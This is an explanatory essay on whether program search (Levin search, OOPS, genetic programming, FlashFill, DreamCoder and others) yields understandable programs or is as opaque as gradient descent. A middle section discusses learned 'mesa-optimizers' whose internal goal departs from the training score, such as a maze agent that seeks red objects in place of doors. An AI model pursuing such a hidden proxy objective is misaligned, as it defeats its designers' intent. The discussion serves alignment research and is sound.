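# Is program search over expressive languages still unstructured search?

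## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Program search is any automatic procedure that generates candidate programs and keeps those that score well on a test or meet a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. Computer scientists have pursued the idea since the 1950s. Its branches include program synthesis, genetic programming, Levin search and neural architecture search, which looks for designs of neural networks. To make most of today's AI, engineers instead set up a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the numbers until the network does well on its training data. The finished network often works very well, but nobody can say what most of the numbers are for.

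Some people think that if AI's opacity comes from gradient descent, program search should avoid it by returning source code, because a programmer can read the code line by line and change a line that looks wrong. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a short article on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, helps to explain the appeal. AI engineers do write readable code, but that code only adjusts the numbers that make up the AI. The article doesn't recommend program search, but a reader might, because a search that returns code seems to remove the unreadable part.

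Some supporters of the claim have built working systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a program search of the same name, in which language models propose changes to a program, automated tests run and score each version, and a database keeps the good ones as material for the next round. One program found this way helps to schedule work in Google's data centres and recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind says that, because the program is human-readable code, it offers "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". Similarly, a Scientific American article describes symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, as "transparent and understandable".

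Sceptics reply that the underlying problem is specifying only a score and a very broad space of candidates, not using gradient descent. Any search set up this way can return something nobody understands, because nobody chose how the result works. It might even return a program that runs its own search for a goal no programmer wrote down.

### Machine learning as a search over programs

One method produces code and the other a mass of numbers, but both can be described as searches over programs. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, describes machine learning in general as "searching over computer programs". Her example is Tic-Tac-Toe. A programmer who plays badly can't write down a good strategy, but can write a template in which any strategy takes in the moves so far and returns a legal next move. A computer can then fill in the template in every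 possible way, play the resulting strategies against each other and keep the one that wins most often.

A search of this kind needs a space of candidates, a score (also called the objective, loss, reward or fitness, depending on the field), and a rule for choosing what to try next. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the score is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rule is to try everything, which is possible in principle because the game has at most nine moves, with at most nine choices at each. When the space is too large for that, many methods use local search. They start from a random candidate, make small changes, keep a change when it improves the score, and repeat.

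Gradient training is local search that uses calculus, rather than trial and error, to choose each step. For example, a tiny model, $y = ax$, has one adjustable number, $a$, and one training example: when $x$ is 2, $y$ should be 6. If $a$ starts at 1, the model's answer is 2 and the squared error is $(2-6)^2 = 16$. The slope of the error at that point is −16, which means that raising $a$ slightly will lower the error. The algorithm raises $a$ by 16 times a small step size, say 0.1, which brings $a$ to 2.6 and the error down to 0.64. A second step brings $a$ to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03. A large network has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the algorithm calculates a slope for each one. The full list of slopes is called the gradient. Cotra likens this to trying every possible small tweak at once.

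On her description, deep learning is one kind of program search, with each setting of the weights as a candidate program. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had similarly written in his essay *Software 2.0* that the programmer picks a network design, which marks out a region of program space, and gradient descent searches that region for a working program. The region has to be continuous so that small steps make sense, and this continuity makes the search efficient. Karpathy repeated the point in a November 2025 post, quoted by Willison (2025), and *Deep learning as program synthesis* presents it as a thesis.

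Cotra attributes much of deep learning's success to how little the programmer has to know beforehand about the form of the solution. That is also a fair explanation of why nobody understands the solution afterwards, and it doesn't depend on gradients. If random mutation replaced gradient descent and nothing else changed, the programmer would know no more than before. Replacing the weights with code is a different change, and whether it makes the solution easier to understand depends a good deal on the language.

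### What a language can express

An expressive language lets a programmer write very many different algorithms. Turing-complete languages, such as Python, are the most expressive. They can express every procedure a computer could carry out, given enough time and memory. Whether a language is Turing-complete often depends on its loops. Suppose a small language has arithmetic and the instruction "repeat this $n$ times", with $n$ fixed before the loop starts. Every program in it eventually stops, but it cannot express some computable functions. Adding "repeat until this condition holds" makes the language Turing-complete, but then a program may run forever, and no general method can tell which programs will. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, points out that finding a program in a Turing-complete language for an arbitrary specification is therefore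 undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Almost all successful systems therefore search for a program, and sometimes they find none.

A domain-specific language gives up that generality by including only a small set of operations chosen for one kind of task. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, uses a language of text transformations. When a user types "Smith, J." beside "John Smith", FlashFill searches for a program that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J." and can also handle the rest of the column. The language can't express a program that plays chess. Gulwani and colleagues note that a single example may still leave millions of programs that fit it. Most of these fit by accident and will give the wrong result on the next row.

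Program spaces are also much larger than they look. A language with 20 symbols has $20^{10}$ candidate strings of length 10, or about 10 trillion. A computer that tests a billion a second would get through them in under three hours. At length 20, which is barely a line of code, there are about $10^{26}$ candidates, and the same computer would need more than three billion years. In 2017, according to Gulwani and colleagues, the best superoptimizer (a system that looks for shorter versions of a piece of code) could explore a space of $10^{79}$ programs. Finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a well-known function for computing digital fingerprints of files, would require exploring a space of $10^{5943}$.

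Brute-force search won't cover a space like that, so something has to narrow it. Much of the disagreement over program search is about what mechanism narrows the space and whether people understand that mechanism.

### Two senses of "unstructured search"

In computer science, a search is "unstructured" when nothing narrows the space. The standard example, from Grover (1996), *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, is an unsorted database of $N$ items, exactly one of which meets some condition. An ordinary computer can only examine the items one by one, looking at $N/2$ of them on average. A wrong guess rules out one item and gives no information about the others. *Information and Computation*, a review of quantum computing, calls a problem unstructured when the solver assumes nothing about the function being searched.

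Guessing a number between 1 and a million takes about 500,000 tries on average if the guesser learns only whether each guess is right, but at most 20 if the guesser also learns whether the number is higher or lower. Gradient training gets something like this higher-or-lower feedback for every weight, and most program searches also use past scores to decide what to try next, so hardly any of these methods is unstructured by the computer scientists' standard.

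The dispute about AI turns on another sense of the phrase. There, an unstructured search is one in which people fix the score and a broad space of candidates but not how the solution is to work inside. *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which presents a system in the same family as AlphaEvolve, states the goal of such a search in one line. Slightly simplified, it is

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} R(p)$$

The formula means that, of all the programs $p$ in the space $P$, we want the one with the highest score $R$. It contains no other terms, so if $P$ is broad and $R$ measures only performance, people have left the program's inner workings entirely open.

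Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers an extreme case of the idea in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*. He imagines a magic box that takes any scoring rule and returns whatever scores best, using little compute. One could use the box to find a program that predicts a stream of sensor data, then use it again to find a policy that earns a high reward according to those predictions. Christiano calls the resulting AI "unaligned" and offers it as a benchmark for safer designs to beat. The worry is the same whether the box uses gradients, mutation or some other method.

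Real searches differ from the box in that they stop at a program that scores well enough, and a large space usually holds many such programs. Which one a search finds can depend on how it moves through the space.

### Programs that run a search of their own

Some of those high-scoring programs may be optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer; its designer did the optimizing. An optimizer found by a search for programs or networks is a learned optimizer, which the literature calls a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below".

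One program might solve a set of mazes by storing a table of turns, while another builds a map, lists possible routes and picks the shortest. Both might get a perfect score on the test mazes, but only the route-planner is a learned optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues classify a system as a learned optimizer by its internal structure, so its behaviour alone doesn't settle whether it is one.

The distinction matters because the internal objective can differ from the score. In a maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, the designers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent whose internal objective is "reach something red" does perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. The paper deals mostly with neural networks, but a footnote extends the possibility to any sufficiently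 expressive learned system, which would include programs in an expressive language. How often searches produce systems with their own internal objectives is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues also set aside the case where people ask for an optimizer and get one, as happened when AlphaEvolve designed parts of a gradient-based procedure for discovering ways to multiply matrices.

### Where structure can lie

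People who call a search "structured" may have the language in mind, or the procedure, or the result. These can come apart.

A language's structure limits which programs can be written in it. *Dimensions in Program Synthesis* (2010) described the field by how users express their intent, which programs the system searches over and which search technique it uses, and the 2017 survey kept that scheme. These dimensions describe what people put into a synthesizer. Gulwani and colleagues make one encouraging remark about the programs that come out, which is that when people supply a grammar, the search can be more efficient and the programs are easier to interpret because they derive from the grammar. This is convincing for FlashFill but much less so for Python, whose grammar excludes very little.

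Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to find Python programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They contrast these "interpretable" programs with black-box neural networks, but also observe that a neural network can itself be written as a program. Choosing Python therefore could not guarantee readable results, so they added a readability term to the score. This term, Halstead effort, uses the operators and operands in a piece of code to estimate how hard it is to understand. AlphaEvolve searched for the form of each program, and an inner loop of gradient descent fitted the numbers in it.

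The procedure can shape a program even when the language and the task stay the same. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026), different language models served as the proposer, the component that suggests candidates, and all received the instruction "Use up to 3 features." OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed it. Anthropic's Claude models produced programs with 10 to 30 features, and those programs generalized better. Program search can also use gradients. The system in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) treats a program's discrete symbols as continuous quantities and improves the program by gradient ascent from several starting points. The symbols are also learned, so a printed program would list operations whose meanings no person had chosen.

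Structure in the result means that the finished program divides into parts with clear jobs. Code is readable if a person can follow each step, and understandable if a person can say why it works and what it will do on new inputs. Code can be readable without being understandable. For example, anyone with patience can check the arithmetic in AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, but *ResearchEVO* (2026), which promotes a rival system, describes the method's coefficients as ones "whose optimality no human can explain".

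Conversely, gradient training can produce something people understand very well. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained small circuits to recognize family relations and properties of graphs. Gradient descent chose both the weights and the connections. A separate procedure then extracted a logical formula from each circuit and tried to prove that it matched the intended rule on every finite family or graph. One circuit output about −8.4 for anyone without a father and about 15.4 for anyone with one, whatever the rest of the family looked like, so its rule was exactly "there is someone who is this person's father".

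The proof succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks. It relied heavily on people, who had fixed a narrow circuit design and written down the correct rule in advance for the checker to compare against. A perfect test score was a poor substitute for the proof. Of ten circuits trained to recognize the relation "sister", six made no errors on held-out data, and only one passed the proof.

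## How Levin search, genetic programming and program synthesis find programs

Levin search comes about as close as an algorithm can to needing only a score and a space of candidates. People choose a Turing-complete language and write a checker, code that tests whether a proposed answer solves the problem. The computer then runs every program in the language, a little at a time, until the checker accepts an answer. Genetic programming and program synthesis require people to specify more, and can find much longer programs as a result.

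### Levin search

Someone who doesn't know which of two algorithms solves a puzzle faster can run both at once, each at half speed. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, presents Levin search as the same method applied to all algorithms at once. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't get equal shares of the computer's time. Instead, a program that is $l$ bits long gets a share of $2^{-l}$, so a two-bit program gets a quarter and a three-bit program gets an eighth.

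No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so the search goes in phases. In phase $k$, as Schaul and Schmidhuber explain in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, the computer runs every program of at most $k$ bits for up to $2^{k-l}$ steps, where $l$ is the program's length in bits. If the checker accepts none of the answers, phase $k+1$ begins and each program gets twice as many steps. In a language with only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, phase 3 allows them 4, 2, 1 and 1 steps, for a total of 8, or $2^3$. Phase $k$ never takes more than $2^k$ steps as long as no program is the beginning of another, which the language's designers can ensure.

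Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the time to check its answer. In phase 29 it gets $2^9 = 512$ steps, which is too few. In phase 30 it gets 1,024 and finishes. All thirty phases together take fewer than $2^{31}$ steps, or about 2.1 billion, so a computer that does a billion steps a second needs about two seconds. A 40-bit program that is just as fast would succeed in phase 50, within $2^{51}$ steps. That would take about a million times longer, or 26 days, and a 60-bit program would take 75,000 years.

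Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a short proof of the general rule, due to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If the successful program has $l$ bits and needs $t$ steps, then

$$\text{total time} < 2^{l+1} \cdot t$$

The proof assumes that the program exactly uses up its allowance in the last phase. An allowance can be up to twice what the program needs, so in the worst case the bound doubles.

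Levin search is famous for a theorem that Leonid Levin stated without proof in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). According to the theorem, any problem whose answers are quick to check has an algorithm that takes the best possible time, apart from a constant factor and an added term that depends on the length of the input. Levin search is such an algorithm. If an undiscovered program could timetable $n$ trains in $n^2$ steps, Levin search would take a constant times $n^2$ steps, and the constant would be the same for any number of trains.

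Levin search improves on brute force. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) points out that listing all possible answers will always find a checkable answer, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the answer's length. In Levin search, the exponential factor depends on the length of the program instead, and a short program can print a very long answer.

The constant is usually too large for the search to be practical. Schaul and Schmidhuber calculate that a 50-bit program means a slowdown of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Fifty bits is only about six characters of ordinary text. At the same rate, a 60-character line of code takes 480 bits, and Schmidhuber writes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond $2^{500}$ "do not even make sense within this universe". Marcus Hutter's algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002)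 cuts the multiplying factor to 5. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and spends most of its time running the fastest program that has such a proof. But the proof search adds a fixed amount of time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the algorithm is no more usable in practice.

The theorem holds for any Turing-complete language, but in practice the choice of language decides whether the search ever ends. A program that takes 60 bits in one language may take 20 in another that has a suitable instruction built in. Schaul and Schmidhuber exploit this by giving short codes to instructions that people expect to be useful. They describe the trade-off between generality and speed as unavoidable. At the extreme, the language contains a single program, zero bits long, that somebody wrote by hand. Their own test was still Levin search, but it came fairly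 close to that extreme because people had supplied the algorithms. Each "program" ran one of two existing solvers for logic problems, with a choice of random starting points for one of them. The combination was never more than three times slower than the better solver.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Levin search starts from scratch on every new problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), first described in 2002 and published in a journal in 2004, stores each successful program so that later programs can call it or edit a copy of it. On a new task, OOPS spends half its time testing extensions of the most recent successful program and half testing fresh programs. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, so the search tries some continuations sooner than others.

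Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 30 disks need more than a billion. At the time, planning programs that search through sequences of moves tended to fail above 15 disks. But a short recursive procedure handles any number of disks. It calls itself to move all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and then calls itself again to move the others on top of it.

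At first, OOPS got no further than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it thirty easier tasks, writing $n$ 1s followed by $n$ 2s for each $n$ from 1 to 30. For the first five tasks, OOPS kept extending its old program with instructions for the new case, which produced a long, clumsy program that could solve only those five. On the sixth, it found a new recursive program of five instructions before it found an extension that worked. That program solved all the remaining tasks in about 20 milliseconds. All thirty tasks together took about a third of a day.

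OOPS then returned to the Towers of Hanoi, and within about three days it found a ten-instruction program that works for any number of disks. The whole run of 60 tasks took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs. The first three instructions of the Hanoi program make the search more likely to try instructions from the earlier solution, including those for defining a procedure and making it call itself. Schmidhuber estimates that this sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000. Without the practice tasks, the search would have taken several years.

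Schmidhuber also gave the search a good deal of help. The language had 73 instructions, including one that moves a disk from the source peg to the destination peg and two that swap the roles of the pegs. With recursion, these three are nearly everything the standard solution needs. Every program also received the number of disks and a label for each peg, which he calls "substantial, nontrivial prior knowledge". Between the two sets of tasks, he changed by hand which instructions the search favoured.

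The hand-set odds don't explain the success, though. Schmidhuber calculated that the seven key instructions in the Hanoi program would have been about as likely without those odds. OOPS still had to find the right sequence of seven among roughly 11 trillion. In Levin's terms, that is a program of about 43 bits, which is a fair measure of what the search contributed once people had chosen the instructions and the practice tasks.

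### Genetic programming

In genetic programming, the computer keeps a population of programs and makes new ones by altering and combining those that score well. The computer scientist John Koza set out the standard version in a 1992 book. Each program is usually a tree. The tree for $(x+1) \times y$ has the multiplication at the top, the addition and $y$ below it, and $x$ and 1 below the addition. The computer can replace any branch with any other and still have a program that runs, if every operation accepts whatever the others produce, so designers often define division by zero to give 1 instead of an error.

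*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a page from Koza's company, traces a run small enough to follow by hand. The run searches for a program that outputs $x^2 + x + 1$ for every $x$ between −1 and 1. People choose the ingredients, which are $x$, constants and the four arithmetic operations. They also choose the score, which is the area between the program's curve and the target curve. The run stops when a program scores below 0.01.

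The computer begins with four random programs:

| Program | Equivalent to | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $(x+1)-0$ | $x+1$ | 0.67 |
| $(x \times x)+1$ | $x^2+1$ | 1.00 |
| $2+0$ | $2$ | about 1.7 |
| $x$ | $x$ | 2.67 |

Selection favours programs with low errors but is partly random, so a poor program occasionally survives. In this run, the computer copies the best program, $(x+1)-0$, unchanged into the next generation. It then mutates the third program by replacing the 2 with a random new branch, $x/x$. The program now outputs 1 everywhere, and its error falls to 1.00.

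Finally, the computer applies crossover, which swaps branches between two parents. It exchanges the branch $x+1$ in the first program with the leftmost $x$ in the second. One offspring, $x-0$, is no use. The other is $((x+1) \times x)+1$, which equals $x^2+x+1$. Its error is zero, so the run stops.

The page calls the example contrived, and real runs are much bigger. Populations contain thousands or millions of programs, and crossover produces about 90% of each new generation. But even the small run shows that people leave the program's form open. Nobody specified the factored form $(x+1) \times x$, and most people wouldn't write the formula that way. The score depends only on the output, so the useless "$-0$" doesn't affect it. In long runs, programs tend to grow as they accumulate useless code like this. Practitioners call this bloat and usually limit the size of the trees.

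Genetic programming often searches a much narrower language than its name suggests. Schmidhuber complained in 2002 that most systems didn't allow loops or recursion, which he considered a main reason to search for programs. Programs limited to the four operations of arithmetic can only approximate an exponential function, however long the population evolves.

### How much a score can help

Crossover worked in Koza's example because partly right programs scored better than wrong ones. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) analyses what happens when the score is less informative. It covers every search that gets information about a program only through its score, including Levin search and evolution. Its central quantity is the coupling width, the largest number of choices in a program that must all change together before the score changes.

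In one of Silva's examples, a program contains unknown two-way choices. For programs of the same length with 20 such choices, the best possible search needs an average of 11 tries if the score reflects each choice separately, 63 if the score changes only when a block of five is right, and about 524,000 if all 20 must be right at once.

Silva also proves what he calls a conservation law. Leaving out some small terms, it is

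$$\text{bits of structure supplied} + \log_2(\text{candidates to score}) \geq \text{length of the shortest program in bits}$$

Each bit of knowledge that people build into the search at best halves it. If the shortest solution is 60 bits long and they build in 40 bits of knowledge, about $2^{20}$, or a million, candidates may still remain. The law describes the worst case and holds only under strict conditions. For instance, only one program can reproduce the target exactly, and the score must show only whether a program does so. Many practical problems are easier. Koza's score, for example, gave partial credit.

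A search can also avoid this computation by using information other than the score. In one version of the 20-choice problem, every choice can be worked out from the first number in the target data with a little arithmetic, so a method that examines the data hardly has to search. Silva built a system that combines this kind of inference with ordinary search and ran it on 3,914 number sequences. For 2,383 of them, it found a short program that also predicted the next terms. Many of the sequences were duplicates, and the system succeeded on 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones, or 29%.

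The drawback of inference is that each method finds only the kinds of program it can infer. Silva proves that this is unavoidable if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers assume. In that case, every fast method misses nearly all the targets in some family, even though each of those targets has a short, fast program.

### A spreadsheet task

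Program synthesizers get much of their information from the specification and the rules of the language rather than from a score. They use this information to discard candidates, often before running them. A small example is FlashFill's task of turning "John Smith" into "Smith, J."

In Python, the expression `s.split()[1]+", "+s[0]+"."` does the conversion in 26 characters. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so there are roughly $10^{51}$ strings of that length, nearly all of them gibberish.

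Now suppose that someone designs a language just for names. A program is a list of up to five pieces, which the computer joins together in order. There are twelve pieces to choose from:

- the first, second, third or last word of the input
- the initial of any of those words
- a space, a comma, a full stop or a hyphen

This language has 271,452 programs. A computer that tests a billion a second could test them all in less than a thousandth of a second. The choice of language has cut the search from about 171 bits to 18.

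A synthesizer doesn't need to test all of those either. In top-down enumeration, it builds programs from the outside in, or here from left to right, and checks each partial program. Each new piece adds to the right of the output, so the synthesizer keeps a partial program only if its output is a beginning of "Smith, J.". Of the twelve possible first pieces, four pass: the second word, the last word, and the initials of those two. The initials soon fail because no piece can supply "mith". The synthesizer keeps the words and adds a comma, a space, the initial of the first word and a full stop. It tests 132 partial programs in all.

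Two complete programs remain, one that begins with the second word and one that begins with the last. Both fit the example, but they turn "Mary Ann Jones" into "Ann, M." and "Jones, M." respectively. The example can't settle which is right, so either the user gives another one or the designers decide in advance which programs to prefer. FlashFill, whose real language is richer, stores the programs that fit in a compact form instead of listing them one by one. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of systems that combine symbolic code with neural networks, calls this a version-space technique.

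Bottom-up enumeration starts with the smallest programs and combines them into larger ones. When two programs give the same output on every example, the synthesizer usually keeps only one, which greatly reduces the number of combinations it has to try. But the dropped program may be the one that works on new inputs. If the task is to extract surnames and the only example is "John Smith", "second word" and "last word" both return "Smith", so the synthesizer might drop "last word", which is the one that returns the surname for "Mary Ann Jones".

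The small language cannot turn lowercase letters into capitals, so if the user wants "SMITH, J.", the search will fail however long it runs. The search was quick because whoever chose words, initials and punctuation as the pieces had already worked out most of the solution.

### Types and proofs

A type labels the kind of value that part of a program takes in or returns, such as a number, a piece of text or a list. If a gap in a program requires a number, only an operation that returns a number can fill it. Suppose a language has 30 operations, five of which return numbers. A partial program with six such gaps has 729 million completions if the synthesizer ignores types and 15,625 if it respects them. Using types to narrow the search in this way is called type-directed search, and it relies on people to decide what types each operation has.

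Some languages have types precise enough to act as part of the specification. Stephen Diehl's blog post *The λ in the Machine* gives the example of joining two lists. The programmer declares that joining lists of length $n$ and $m$ must produce a list of length $n+m$, and writes most of the code, leaving a gap. The synthesizer searches for an expression of the right type to fill the gap and finds a recursive call on the rest of the first list. The type guarantees that the result has the right length, but not that its elements are in the right order.

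A complete logical specification removes that uncertainty. In deductive synthesis, which dates from the late 1960s, the computer looks for a proof that a suitable output exists for every input, then extracts the program from the proof. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, work through a function that checks whether a number is less than or equal to everything in a list. If the list is empty, nothing can violate the condition, so the program returns "true". For a longer list, the proof compares the number with the first element and then uses the result for the rest, which becomes an "if" followed by a recursive call in the program. Someone has to write the complete specification, though, which Arnania and colleagues say is often harder than writing the code. For complex software, people also have to guide the proof.

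### Learning from counterexamples

A logical specification usually covers infinitely many inputs, so a computer can't check a program by trying them all. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a proposer looks for a program that meets the specification on a short list of example inputs. A verifier, usually an automated logic solver, then either proves that the program is correct on every input or finds one on which it fails. The failing input is added to the list, and the proposer tries again.

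Take the task of finding the larger of two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$. The specification is that the result must be at least $x$, at least $y$, and equal to one of them. The language has $x$, $y$, addition and "if $a \leq b$ then $c$ else $d$". The proposer always offers a shortest program that fits the examples so far, and it starts with no examples:

| Proposed program | Counterexample from the verifier |
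|---|---|
| $x$ | $x=0$, $y=1$: the result is 0 and should be 1 |
| $y$ | $x=1$, $y=0$: the result is 0 and should be 1 |
| $x+y$ | $x=1$, $y=1$: the result is 2 and should be 1 |
| if $x \leq y$ then $y$ else $x$ | None: the program is correct for all whole numbers |

The loop took four proposals. A counterexample is much more useful than a low score because it eliminates a whole class of programs. The input $x=0$, $y=1$ rules out $x$, $x+x$, $x+x+x$ and everything else that depends on $x$ alone. The third proposal, $x+y$, was wrong but matched both examples available at the time, so a system that stopped there would have returned it.

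People provide the language and the specification. The specification covers only the result, so a far more roundabout program for finding the larger of two numbers would also satisfy it. The program above is simple because the proposer tries short programs first.

### Discarding programs without running them

Abstract interpretation lets a computer evaluate many programs at once by calculating with ranges of values instead of single values. Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024), in *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*, use it to find the highest-scoring program in a language and prove that no other scores higher.

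Their running example comes from biology. Researchers want a program that labels each frame of a video of two mice "sniff" or "not sniff". Every candidate program has the form "label the frame 'sniff' if the distance between the mice is at most $\theta$", where the threshold $\theta$ can be any number from 0 to 100. There are two labelled frames, one with a distance of 101 and the label "not sniff", and one with a distance of 65 and the label "sniff".

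The synthesizer splits the thresholds into two halves. Any threshold from 0 to 50 labels both frames "not sniff", so every program in that half gets exactly one right. With a threshold from 50 to 100, a program always gets the first frame right and may get the second right, so its accuracy is between 50% and 100%. The synthesizer therefore splits the upper half next, at 75. Every threshold from 75 to 100 gets both frames right. No program can beat 100%, so the search ends, having covered infinitely many programs without testing any single threshold.

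Mell and colleagues apply the same idea to complete programs with several numerical thresholds. The synthesizer calculates the best score each group of programs could reach, explores the most promising group first, and discards a group once a known program matches its best possible score. This guarantees the best score only on the labelled examples. Thresholds of 99 and 76 do equally well on these two frames but could behave very differently on the next video.

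### DreamCoder's growing library

All of these methods search more easily in a well-chosen language, and people have to choose it. According to Chedid, Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a machine could improve its own language by building new programs out of references to earlier solutions. Each reference is much shorter than the code it stands for, so the slowdown in Levin search would shrink exponentially. OOPS was one attempt at this, and DreamCoder is a more recent one.

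DreamCoder starts with a basic programming language and a collection of tasks, each with examples of what the program should do. Diehl describes a cycle with a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. While awake, the system searches for programs that solve the tasks. While asleep, it looks for recurring patterns in the solutions and adds them to its library as new operations. It also trains a neural network to suggest which operations to try on which tasks. In the next cycle, it searches with the larger library and the better-trained network, and can solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

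A library can make search much faster. Suppose a language has 16 operations, so that each takes 4 bits to name, and a task needs a program of 16 operations, or 64 bits. If the same pattern of six operations occurs twice in that program, the system can add the pattern to the library as a seventeenth operation. The program then has six parts and takes about 25 bits, so a search that tries programs in order of length finds it nearly a trillion times faster. But naming any operation now takes slightly more than 4 bits, so a 16-part program that doesn't use the new operation grows by about 1.4 bits and becomes 2.6 times harder to find. A library therefore helps only if later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

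Chaudhuri shows part of the library that DreamCoder built from data simulated with physics equations. The starting language had arithmetic and some general list operations. DreamCoder added vector addition, the dot product, and the inverse square, which appears in the law of gravity. People chose the starting operations and the tasks, but the search produced these additions, so it partly determined the language in which DreamCoder writes its later programs.

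### Comparing the methods

These methods differ enormously in how many candidates they try. OOPS tested 94 billion beginnings of programs, while the system in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scored nine programs for one group of tasks. That system works with 125 blocks of code that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted from step-by-step records of tasks. Both are program search, and so is neural architecture search, whose language is a set of network layers and connections to choose from.

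The name therefore tells us very little about how much people decided in advance. In the table below, people supply little more than a checker for Levin search, but most of the solution for FlashFill. The stopping rules also matter, because counterexample-guided synthesis accepts a program only once it is proven to meet the specification, while genetic programming accepts one that does well enough on some examples.

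| Method | Language | Proposer | Score or test | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | Any Turing-complete language | Enumerator that gives shorter programs more time | Checker accepts or rejects each answer | First accepted answer |
| OOPS | Turing-complete; 73 instructions for the Towers of Hanoi | Enumerator that extends and reuses earlier programs | Pass or fail on the tasks so far | A program passes, and the next task begins |
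| Genetic programming | Trees of chosen operations, often without loops | Random mutation and crossover | Size of the error on examples | Error below a threshold, or a limit on generations |
| FlashFill | Small language for transforming text | Enumeration with pruning, using compact sets of programs | Exact match with the user's examples | Choice of the preferred program among those that fit |
| Counterexample-guided synthesis | Usually a restricted language | Enumerator or logic solver | Verifier compares the program with the full specification | Verifier proves the program correct |
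| Mell and colleagues | Domain-specific language with numerical thresholds | Search that splits groups of programs, most promising first | Accuracy on labelled examples | Proof that no other program can score higher |
| DreamCoder | Basic language plus a library that grows | Enumerator with a neural network as guide | Fit to each task's examples | A program fits, or time runs out |
| *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | Basic operations plus 125 blocks from a language model | Small edits that pass a type check | Average of two runs on training tasks | Three rounds without improvement, or the end of the budget |

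## The view that searching for programs is still unstructured search

People who search for programs sometimes treat code as inherently understandable. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a search in which language models write programs that pair two sets of mathematical objects one to one. One advantage the paper cites is that code "leads to intrinsic interpretability since an expert can directly examine" it.

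Sceptics doubt that examining the code will get the expert very far. Their argument has four steps:

1. A Turing-complete language contains every neural network that a computer can run, so choosing such a language excludes nothing.
2. A score measures what a program does, not whether people can follow it.
3. Most programs that score well don't divide into parts with clear jobs.
4. So a search will return an understandable program only if something besides the score selects for one.

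A programmer can turn a neural network into an ordinary program with only a table of its weights and a short interpreter, which multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. In a Python file, the interpreter would take a few pages and the weights, at ten characters each, would take 1.75 trillion characters. A reader could follow each step of the arithmetic without learning anything new about GPT-3.

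The language contains this program, but a search might never reach it. Levin search, for example, would spend effectively no time running a program this long. So the first step shows only that a Turing-complete language doesn't guarantee an understandable result. The search could still favour understandable programs for some other reason.

It is hard to dispute that scores don't measure clarity, as the useless "−0" in Koza's example shows. Adding speed or memory use to the score doesn't help distinguish clear code from tangled code. Most of the disagreement is about what typical high-scoring programs look like.

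### Search and design

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Search versus design* (2020) that programs found by search will usually be tangled. He writes that engineers alternate between construction and factoring when they design something. In construction, they put materials together until something works. In factoring, they divide the result into parts and give each part a "helpful story", Flint's term for a description that is both simple and accurate.

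One of Flint's examples is Postgres, a widely used database program. A programmer needs to know that one command adds a row to a table and another gets the row back. Rows and tables aren't a full account of what happens in the computer's memory, but a programmer who relies on them won't get unpleasant surprises. Flint calls something comprehensible if it has a helpful story and consists of parts that are themselves comprehensible, joined by only a limited amount of construction. A car meets this definition, but a living tree doesn't, even after centuries of research. A neural network that tells cats from dogs has a helpful story on the outside, since a picture goes in and a label comes out, but nobody can divide its inside into comprehensible parts.

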